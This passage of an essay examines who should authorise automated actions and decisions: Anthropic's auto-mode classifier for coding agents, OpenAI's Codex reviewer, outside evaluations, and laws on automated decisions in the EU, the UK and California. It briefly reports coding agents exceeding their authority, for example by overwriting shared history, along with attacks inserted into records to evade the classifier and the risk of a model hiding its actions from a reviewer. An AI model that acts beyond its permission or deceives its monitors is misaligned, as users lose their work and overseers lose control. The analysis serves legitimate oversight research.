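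Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. It resembles the test with planted flaws that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes for company staff. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also had the classifier judge the same commands.

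The testers blocked 13.6 per cent and the classifier 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures allow a fuller breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both needed to approve every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change.

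Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may have other causes, such as riskier projects among people who kept manual approval. An AI model graded the harm, and the sample includes only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data.

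#### How much the experiment shows

The experiment has several weaknesses. Anthropic ran it on its own product and published it to justify a change it wanted to make. The testers, hired through an outside vendor, had no project of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Someone who could wipe out her own company's database might read more carefully than a tester, or she might be more absorbed in her work and read even less.

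I would therefore put little weight on the exact figure of 13.6 per cent.

However, the gap between the testers and the classifier is so wide that the testers' lack of a stake could explain it only if people with a stake would be far more attentive.

The comparison is also between auto mode and people who click through prompts. Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

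### Why the miss rates differ

Anthropic has published several figures for how often the classifier misses something dangerous. They come from different tests.

| What the classifier had to catch | Missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which agents at Anthropic had gone too far | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
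| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands and missed the other 11 per cent. The commands were obviously dangerous, so the classifier mostly had to recognise danger.

The 17 per cent comes from real sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. This figure is the most relevant to authorisation, but it rests on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

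The 7 per cent figure comes from a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that Apollo shared, and Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This is a real improvement because the tests before and after were comparable. The 17, 11 and 7 per cent figures can't be read as a trend, because each measures a different task.

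A classifier can also be too strict. The March version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Jing and colleagues took a model that had made one wrong approval in 1,215 requests and added a second model that also had to agree. The second model removed the wrong approval but rejected 171 requests that people had properly authorised. Jing and colleagues warn that users who meet too many such refusals may switch the protection off.

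### Tests by outsiders

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the risk or the possible extent of the damage was not, as with the branches. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that the classifier never saw. An agent can therefore sometimes edit a file to do something the classifier would have blocked as a command. The requests were deliberately ambiguous, and the test was done soon after the launch.

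*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared auto mode with other automated approvers on 682 tasks designed to lead a careless agent into harm. With no approver, 19.7 per cent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8 per cent with auto mode. This benefit is much smaller than Anthropic's experiment might suggest. However, Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models, so they tested its design more than the product Anthropic sells. The percentages also count tasks that ended in harm, not dangerous commands the classifier missed.

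They explain part of the problem with a common command that clears out temporary files before rebuilding a program. A file inside each project defines what the command does, so it may delete only the temporary files in one project but the program's source code in another. An approver that reads only the command can't tell which will happen. Neither can most users, so a person who approves it has authorised a clean-up, not the loss of her code. Wu and colleagues' own system first runs each command in a sealed copy of the project and shows the approver what changed. With it, 6.7 per cent of tasks ended in harm, though they have an obvious interest in that comparison too.

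#### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI released a similar mode for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Codex acts freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to do anything outside it. In auto-review mode, a separate agent gives or refuses that approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the limits on the main agent stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

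In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. The reviewer refused seven, and Codex stopped to ask the user about three of those, whereas manual approval would have interrupted her 720 times. The reviewer also refused 90.3 per cent of invented test cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. The OpenAI researchers caution that people have misled the reviewer, and that it offers no guarantee against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

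Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that its classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of chats in this mode lead to an interruption.

The companies use similar systems but have made different choices about who turns them on. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), in May 2026 Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless she had chosen the automated reviewer.

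### What people do with experience

Users were already giving Claude Code more freedom before auto mode existed. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users who had completed around 750 sessions.

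Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users' approach suits work they can undo, but it is a poor way to supervise an agent that might delete a shared branch, because the branch would be gone before they stepped in.

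Growing trust is only one possible explanation for the change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have wanted more independence from the start and only later found the setting. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Even among the most experienced users, more than half of sessions kept some manual approval.

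#### Regret after saying yes

Pochampally and colleagues had students try out a general-purpose agent and found that people can regret a delegation even when they made it explicitly. All 20 students said the riskiest part of having the agent email a professor was that it didn't ask for confirmation. One of them had told the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

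This student probably did authorise the email under the definition above, because the instruction was explicit and the student knew where the message would go. The student's regret suggests that people sometimes realise they wanted to keep a decision only after giving it away. An agent that shows the message before sending it gives them a chance to realise this while they can still stop it, and 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews.

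The study can't show how common such regret is. The researchers assigned the email task, so the students' instructions to the agent were not entirely their own. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and this version of the agent sent emails without showing them to the students first. The email also went to a test account, and students might have felt more strongly about a message to a real professor.

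### Protection, or a line that someone else moved

On one reading of the Claude Code case, the machine protects what users want better than their own clicks do. Hardly any programmer wants to leak her passwords or delete her colleagues' work. If she would approve a command that does this because it is the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, her click is a poor guide to what she wants. A classifier that blocks the command serves her better, and manual approval gives her control that she isn't really using.

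On the other reading, a provider has moved the boundary by changing a default. Anthropic decided that a machine would approve actions unless the user objected, wrote the basic rules for what counts as risky, and chose which of the user's own permissions to ignore. Its interest in this goes beyond safety, since auto mode makes its models more practical for long tasks, and Anthropic advertises that teams using it complete more work.

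Both readings are right, because one is about whether the classifier protects users and the other is about whether they authorised it. The evidence that it protects them is fairly good where the danger is obvious. Whether they authorised it depends on what they knew and chose. Anna would still be entitled to object if a bank managed her savings without asking her, even if it protected them very well.

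Anthropic could reply that users didn't authorise the old default, manual approval, either, because the company chose that too. That is true, so returning to it wouldn't make the default the user's own choice. But under manual approval, a user who had never looked at the settings could still refuse each action, whereas in auto mode she has to know about the setting to get that power back.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, users who had never chosen a mode received a notice in the product, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Some of those who had chosen another mode were asked once whether to switch. Anyone can change modes with a keyboard shortcut, and a company's administrators can fix a mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. So the delegation is visible and easy to reverse, which makes it better than many changes to software settings. It is reasonable to say that Claude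 decides on behalf of a user who read the notice and stayed in auto mode, but if she closed the notice unread, it was Anthropic that chose to let Claude decide.

The wider rollout is harder to defend on the published evidence. Anthropic states that its figures apply only to Claude Code. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and many know what a permission prompt is for. Someone who uses a Claude app for her correspondence may have neither advantage. Other people see what she sends and nobody can undo it, and the students reacted most strongly to actions of that kind. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic employees, almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. That suggests they trust it, but they also understand it unusually well.

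### Approving the plan and checking the steps

As a middle course, people can approve plans while machines check the individual steps. Users' behaviour gives this some support, since they reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of actions. Users see a plan before the work begins, when they are still thinking about what they want. Plans also involve questions they are likely to have a view on, such as which branches are old, rather than whether a line of code is safe.

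In the branches example, the agent could propose deleting twelve branches on the user's own computer and none on the shared server. The user might cross out two that she still needs. The classifier would then compare each command with the approved list and block anything that touched the server. Its worst weakness in Anthropic's tests was treating vague remarks as consent, and an approved list would be much clearer evidence of what the user had agreed to.

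Claude Code already asks some questions of this kind. In the February data, its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 11 per cent were requests for approval. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps only if the agent can recognise when it needs an answer.

The figure of 39 per cent needs some caution, though, since a user who rejects a plan may prefer another design and not have noticed any danger. The experiment with testers put the dangerous command in an ordinary permission prompt, so it doesn't show whether people would spot one on the second page of a plan. Researchers could test this by hiding a harmful step in a plan and counting how many people object. People might also begin to approve plans by reflex if they saw thirty a day.

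Plans also leave out details. "Rebuild the program" sounds harmless even in the project where the clean-up command deletes the source code. The machine that checks the steps should therefore look at what a command would change, as Wu and colleagues' system does, and ask the user again if that goes beyond what she approved. Before an irreversible action such as sending an email, it also makes sense to show her the finished message, even if sending it was in the plan.

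Anna could run her household this way. On the first of the month, the assistant might show her nine bills it intends to pay, a cheaper electricity contract, and a deduction of 300 euros from Ben's deposit. She could read the list in two minutes, reject the contract and leave the rest to the assistant. Her approval would settle what happens to her own money, but it would not show that Ben had agreed to the deduction. Her settings alone don't determine whether she has the right to approve it without him.

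## The right of affected people to refuse an automated decision

Ben didn't choose Anna's assistant, but he can argue with her in person about the 300 euros. Most people affected by automated decisions can't do that. Suppose Ben applies online for a 5,000-euro loan to buy a used car, and the bank's software rejects him within a minute. He didn't switch the software on and can't see its settings. The same is true for a benefit claimant whose payments stop overnight, or a patient whose hospital uses AI to read her scan. To have any say in which decisions are left to machines, these people need a right they can use against the organisation that made that choice.

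The best-known right of this kind is the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

### How Article 22 works

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU divided the rule into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Ben's refusal meets all three, and the GDPR's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An automated choice of which car advertisement to show him would normally fail the third condition. If a bank employee had read his payslips and made up her own mind, the refusal would not meet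 the second condition, even if software had sorted the documents for her.

An organisation may still leave such a decision to a machine in three cases:

1. the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person;
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights and interests;
3. the person has explicitly consented.

Ben's bank might rely on the first exception, and a benefit office on the second if a statute allows it to stop payments automatically. Only the third lets the affected person choose whether a machine may decide. Under the other two, a machine may decide even if Ben objects, but he can have a human intervene, give his side and contest the result. According to the Court, a law that authorises automated decisions must also provide at least these safeguards.

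The right to refuse an automated decision is often only a right to appeal it afterwards, when a reversal may come too late. For example, if a seller has promised a car to whoever pays first, a buyer may lose it before a bank employee can reverse an automated refusal.

The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data. A hospital that let software alone decide on a patient's treatment would need her explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. But most diagnostic software only advises a doctor. As long as the doctor really does decide, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the patient can't use it to stop software from analysing her scan.

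#### A prohibition or a right to object

Lawyers long disagreed about what "the right not to be subject to" a decision means. It could be a right to object, like the right to stop junk mail, in which case the bank may automate its refusals until Ben objects. Or it could be a prohibition, in which case the bank may automate them only if one of the three exceptions applies, whether or not anyone objects.

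If Article 22 of the GDPR only gives people a right to object to certain automated decisions, the machine decides unless someone objects. If it prohibits those decisions, a human decides by default. The difference matters most to people who don't know that a machine decided about them, because they can't object.

In SCHUFA, the Court called Article 22(1) of the GDPR a "prohibition in principle" and held that an organisation can breach it even if nobody has invoked it. With the consent exception, this comes close to letting the affected person choose, since a human decides unless she agrees to an automated decision. The other two exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract or authorised by law, make her control much weaker because they don't require her consent.

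### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 applies to decisions, but it is often unclear which step in a process is the decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

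If that was right, SCHUFA wouldn't owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, because it hadn't made a decision. The lender might owe her an explanation but couldn't give it, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The Court saw this as a gap in her protection and a way around Article 22.

It therefore ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. Although the bank formally made the decision, whoever calculated the score had much of the real authority over it.

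Under the ruling, SCHUFA's credit scoring could still be legal, but only if one of the exceptions covered it. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was good enough to provide one.

The Court also did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a credit score for the score itself to count as a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and another refuses 60 after reading their payslips and bank statements. The same score would count as a decision when sent to the first bank, but probably not to the second. The credit agency's legal duties would then depend on how lenders use its scores, which it may not know.

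Still, a test based on lenders' actual practice is better than one based on how they describe it. If the Court had looked only at who signs the refusal, a bank could have avoided Article 22 by paying someone to sign.

### The law in late 2026

#### The EU's proposed revision

In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, set out changes to the GDPR and several other digital laws. The main change to Article 22 concerns the word "necessary" in the contract exception. Under the proposal, the bank could rely on this exception even if an employee could assess Ben's application perfectly well. It is hard to see why the bank would need a machine in that case.

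The law firm Arendt, in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, describes this as a clarification, but the digital rights group EDRi (2026) thinks it would give organisations much more discretion. EDRi is right that the change matters. A bank with 50,000 applications a month can plausibly claim that it needs automation under either version, but one with twenty can hardly do so if "necessary" means that there is no reasonable alternative. The proposal would let the smaller bank automate its decisions too.

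EDRi also objected that the Commission had turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have had doubts about this too. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft from May, appears to describe Article 22 as a right again but keep the looser test of necessity. That wording is in a recital, which explains the law but isn't itself the rule, and the text could still change after May.

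The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that it had agreed its position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions adopt a final text.

#### The United Kingdom

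The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22. The section came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The summary accompanying Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

A British bank can now refuse an applicant automatically without showing that this is necessary for a contract or that the applicant agreed to it. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Restrictions of the old type now apply mainly to sensitive data. Automated decisions also may not rely on one new legal ground for using personal data, which covers purposes such as preventing crime.

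The Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the GDPR does. It is a decision with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. An employee who signs every refusal the software produces would probably not be meaningfully involved. The rule for the intelligence services is looser. It does not restrict a decision if the process lets a human accept, reject or influence it, apparently even if nobody does.

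With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations declaring that certain cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore remove a whole class of decisions from the safeguards even if banks changed nothing.

#### California

California has come closest to a plain right to opt out. The state's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which a machine replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

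Before using the technology, the business must explain what it is for and how it would decide about people who opt out. But it doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. There are further exceptions for hiring, school and university admissions, and allocating work and pay, if the system works as intended and doesn't discriminate unlawfully.

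California's rules on automated decisions apply to businesses, so they don't help someone whose benefits a public agency has stopped. The state's privacy law also leaves out much of the financial and medical information that federal laws already cover, so it doesn't protect many loan applicants and patients.

| | EU | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Machine may not decide alone | Machine may decide alone | Machine may decide alone |
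| Can the person refuse beforehand? | Yes, if consent is the only available exception | Mainly where sensitive data requires her consent | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| What can she do afterwards? | Obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Appeal to a human, if the business relies on that exception |
| Status in late 2026 | In force, revision under negotiation | Fully in force since February 2026 | Compliance required from January 2027 |

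In all three places, an organisation can often let the machine decide first as long as a human is available later. This suits organisations because most people never appeal, and it may also suit many applicants because they get an answer in a minute. Whether it is enough depends on why a person should be entitled to a human decision.

### Why a human should decide

The more interesting arguments for letting people refuse an automated decision would still hold if the machine were as accurate as a person. The obvious argument is that machines make mistakes, but humans make them too, and a better machine would remove this reason.

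Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer one in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), which is mainly about criminal justice. In a democracy, they argue, people who judge others should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgement themselves. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she could one day be in the dock. A machine can't be, so even if it reached the same verdicts as the jury, the defendant would have lost something. The argument runs as follows:

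1. Legitimate judgement requires that the judge and the judged could, in principle, change places.
2. A machine cannot take the place of the person it judges.
3. So judgement by a machine lacks part of what makes judgement legitimate, however accurate it is.

The first step is plausible for a jury. It is less plausible for a wealthy judge who sentences people for crimes of poverty, since she is unlikely ever to be in their position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that what matters in principle is that she is subject to the same law, however unlikely she is to be sentenced under it. But one could then say the same of the legislators who approve a sentencing machine, because the machine could judge them too. To resist this, one has to hold that whoever looks at the individual case must be able to change places with the person being judged, and that it is not enough if only the people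 who wrote the rules could do so.

The argument is also weaker when less is at stake. Convicting someone expresses the community's condemnation, while refusing Ben a car loan is mostly a prediction about money. It would be odd to require that a loan officer be someone who might need a loan herself.

Even where the argument works, it supports a rule that humans must judge criminal cases better than it supports a right for each defendant to refuse a machine. If a verdict needs a human judge to be legitimate, a defendant's preference for a machine shouldn't change that, just as a defendant can't agree to a trial by coin toss.

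#### Refusing an AI diagnosis

A better argument for individual choice comes from medicine. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm use three kinds of reasons to argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning.

Doctors help patients work out what they want. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer may have to choose between an operation that could leave him incontinent and years of check-ups. The better choice depends partly on how he feels about living with an untreated tumour, and he may discover this only by talking it over. If software recommends the operation before that conversation, it may already have settled a question of values for him.

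AI systems can be biased and hard to understand. A patient may reasonably distrust a system if she belongs to a group that was rare in its training data and nobody can explain how it reached its conclusion.

Their last reason concerns society. A patient can accept that the software is good for her and still worry about what will happen to healthcare if everyone uses it. For example, doctors might lose the skill to diagnose without it. Ploug and Holm think such concerns can be rational grounds for refusing to take part.

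This third reason most clearly distinguishes their right from an ordinary demand for quality, because it would still apply however accurate the software became. It is also the easiest to dispute. One patient's refusal will hardly affect the future of medicine, and people don't normally get to choose their hospital's equipment because of its social effects. A patient who dislikes what electronic records are doing to medicine, for example, can't insist on paper ones.

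The argument for letting patients refuse an AI diagnosis draws on their right to refuse treatment, and a patient who turns down a more accurate diagnosis bears most of the risk herself. But she still wants a diagnosis, so she is asking a doctor to produce one another way. This takes little extra work while doctors still read scans themselves. If they have stopped doing so in ten years, the hospital would have to keep specialists in practice for the few patients who refuse, and other patients would face higher charges or longer waits. A right to refuse the AI would then be harder to defend than a right to refuse surgery, although it could still be reasonable if the patients who used it had to pay a fee or wait longer.

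If Ben insists that a person assess his application and that person wrongly approves it, the bank loses money. So unlike the patient, he can't claim that the risk is mostly his own.

### A right to a better machine

Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people have no general right of this kind, at least against the state. He considers four grounds for one and finds that none supports it across the board:

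- **Accuracy.** Humans are not more accurate than machines in general, so a right to a human decision could mean a right to a worse one.
- **Participation and reasons.** People want to be heard and to know why they lost. But many human officials decide from a file without meeting anyone, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that moved them.
- **Individual treatment.** Software judges Ben by what similar people have done. So does a loan officer who has learned from experience to distrust applicants who change jobs often.
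- **Effects on others.** Automated decisions can harm people besides the ones they concern, but so can human decisions, and letting individuals opt out is a poor remedy for a harm that falls on others.

Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, predictions are well calibrated if the predicted rates match what happens, so of 1,000 borrowers to whom the software gives a 10 per cent risk of default, about 100 should default. Huq wants this right to cover fair procedure, privacy and discrimination as well as accuracy.

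The statistical part alone would not be enough. If 10 per cent of all borrowers default, software that gives everyone a risk of 10 per cent is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to refuse. It can also be right on average while overstating the risk of a particular group. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 borrowers are recent immigrants and only four of them default. The software overstates their 2 per cent risk fivefold, but its overall figure is still correct because 96 of the other 800 borrowers default. An immigrant could never discover this from her own refusal letter. She would need the records of all 1,000 borrowers, which a regulator or a court would have to obtain for her.

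Huq's right therefore protects Ben but gives him no say in which decisions are left to machines. He is entitled to a well-calibrated machine, but someone else decides whether it is good enough and whether to use one at all. Calibration also doesn't settle how much risk the bank should accept. Two banks could use the same well-calibrated score, with one refusing people at a 5 per cent risk and the other at 20 per cent.

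His objection is strongest for large numbers of routine decisions, where a human would have five minutes and the same file. If the aim is fewer wrongful refusals, correcting the software helps everyone it misjudges, while a right to a human helps only those who use it. His objection is weaker when the person affected knows something that isn't in the file. Ben might have missed three payments last year because his employer went bankrupt, and a calibrated score would treat him like anyone else who missed three payments. A possible reply is that the bank should let applicants enter such explanations and build software that takes them into account. If the software could do that as well as a careful person, the remaining reason to have a human decide would be something like role reversal, which is a weak reason when the decision is about a car loan.

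The case is harder when someone loses the benefits she lives on. Her claim is against the state, so she can't switch to a competitor, and she may reasonably want to make someone look at her situation before she loses the money she pays rent with. A right to be heard by a person before the payments stop would allow that, even if software still made the first assessment.

### When opting out counts against you

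Even if the law gave Ben an unrestricted right to opt out, it might be unwise for him to use it, because the bank could learn something about him from his refusal.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 900 would repay and 100 would default. The bank makes 100 euros on each loan that is repaid and loses 400 on each one that isn't. On average, it gains from lending when the risk of default is below 100/(100 + 400), or 20 per cent. The average applicant has a risk of 10 per cent, so lending to him is worthwhile.

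Applicants know things about themselves that the bank doesn't, and those with something to hide from the software are more likely to opt out. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants who would default opt out, compared with 5 per cent of those who would repay. Those who would repay may opt out because they object on principle or prefer talking to people.

| | Would repay | Would default | Share who default |
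|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Opt out | 45 | 30 | 40% |
| Accept the machine | 855 | 70 | 7.6% |

Most of the 75 people who opt out would repay, but 40 per cent would default, which is twice the rate the bank can afford. If the human reviewer knows nothing else about them, she will refuse them all, because lending to them would lose the bank money.

She will usually have Ben's file too, but it now has to be much better for her to approve him. Someone who would default is six times as likely to opt out as someone who would repay (30 per cent against 5), so learning that Ben opted out multiplies the odds that he will default by six. If his file suggests a risk of 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9), the opt-out raises her estimate to 40 per cent (6 to 9). The software would approve him at any risk below 20 per cent (1 to 4). For her estimate to fall below that after he opts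 out, his file would have to suggest a risk below 4 per cent (1 to 24). This assumes that the file and the opt-out are separate pieces of evidence. If the file already showed what he wanted to hide, opting out would add less.

The default rate among people who choose a human decision can also rise over time. Once word gets round, those with good files have the most reason to go back to the software. If 30 of the 45 who would repay go back, the remaining group has 15 people who would repay and 30 who would default, a default rate of 67 per cent. Everyone still has the right to a human decision, but hardly anyone with a choice would use it.

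These figures are invented, and the result depends on who opts out. Opting out would be a good sign if careful people were the ones who worried about automated decisions, and no sign either way if the two groups opted out at the same rate. The bank doesn't need to know in advance which is true, because it can look at who repaid.

#### Making the choice safe

The law can forbid organisations from penalising people who opt out. California prohibits retaliation against people who use their privacy rights. In the EU, consent is not freely given if a person can't refuse without detriment, so a bank that treated refusal as a bad sign could invalidate the consent it relies on for everyone else. But a reviewer may become stricter without meaning to punish anyone, because the last ten people who opted out did badly, and an applicant would find this very hard to prove.

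It works better to hide from the reviewer which applicants opted out. The bank could do this by mixing randomly chosen applications into the pile for human review. If it added 225 of the 925 other applications to the 75 from people who opted out, the pile would contain about 47 future defaulters among 300 people, or 16 per cent. That is below the 20 per cent limit, so being in the pile would no longer be enough reason to reject an applicant. The bank would have to do 225 extra reviews, three for every person who opted out.

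An appeal after the decision may also be a better signal than an opt-out before it. Everyone who appeals has already been refused, and because appealing takes time, the people who do it are mostly those who think they have evidence in their favor, such as Ben with a letter from his bankrupt employer's administrator. This is a reason to prefer appeals for loans, if the reviewer really reconsiders the case. Appeals don't help when the first decision does irreversible harm. For those decisions, the safest arrangement is for a human to decide every case without anyone having to ask.

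## Boundaries set collectively, by law and at work

Ben can't arrange on his own for a human to decide every case, whether or not anyone asks. A legislature or regulator has to make that rule for everyone, or a workforce has to agree it with an employer. Asking only whether the individual or the machine should draw the boundary leaves this option out. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. One person's decision to delegate can affect people who had no part in it.
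2. Many people can't refuse a delegation, because the other side has more power.
3. Some boundaries work only if they bind everyone.
4. So people have to set some boundaries jointly.

### Where individual choice runs out

Joint rules become necessary when the people affected by a decision are too numerous, or too hard to identify, for anyone to bargain with them. If Anna lets her car drive itself past a school, the children crossing the road haven't agreed to it, and she can't ask each of them. When the people affected can bargain, they may not need a law. Anna and Ben could write into his lease that she will check every deduction from his deposit herself.

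Bargaining also fails when one side can ignore the other. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them, and a worker can lose his income overnight when the app deactivates his account. A courier could ask for a human to make that decision, but the platform has thousands of other couriers and he needs the income. Moving to another employer might not help, because tools for algorithmic management are hard to avoid. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers reported having at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan, though perhaps few of those tools fire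 anyone.

Stock markets show why some boundaries have to bind everyone. On 6 May 2010, when computers did much of the trading, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares so that people could step in, but other exchanges carried on. Regulators then approved a pause that applied on every exchange when a major share moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. A trader who had switched off his software would have lost business to rivals without calming the market.

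Any one of these problems is enough to justify setting some boundaries jointly. But that leaves open which group should set them and whether it will do so well.

### How laws draw the line

#### Banning a use

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force in August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued.

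Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. Employers may not use it to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use it to predict that someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. These bans apply even if a human reviews the result or the affected person consents.

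Under the ban, a manager may still conclude from an employee's face that she is bored, but may not use a machine to do so. This makes sense if the harm lies in having a machine watch her face all day, because a fairer decision at the end wouldn't undo that harm.

#### Making oversight possible

Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them in use. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

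Ben's bank could comply with Article 14 and still refuse him automatically, because someone must be able to overrule the software but nobody has to look at his case. If nobody looked at it, the bank would fall short of what the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls meaningful oversight, which is active involvement that improves the system's decisions. Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

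Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

#### Automating only with permission

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, a public authority may leave a decision entirely to a machine only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion. The second requirement excludes cases where officials may choose what to do once the facts are established, and cases where they have leeway in judging whether the facts meet a vague condition.

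Suppose an authority must issue a permit to anyone who lives on a certain street and pays the fee. The law could let software issue these permits. But if the authority may also waive the fee in cases of hardship, an official has to decide whether to waive it. Lawmakers grant discretion so that someone can weigh the particular case, and a program that applies one fixed rule to everyone doesn't do that.

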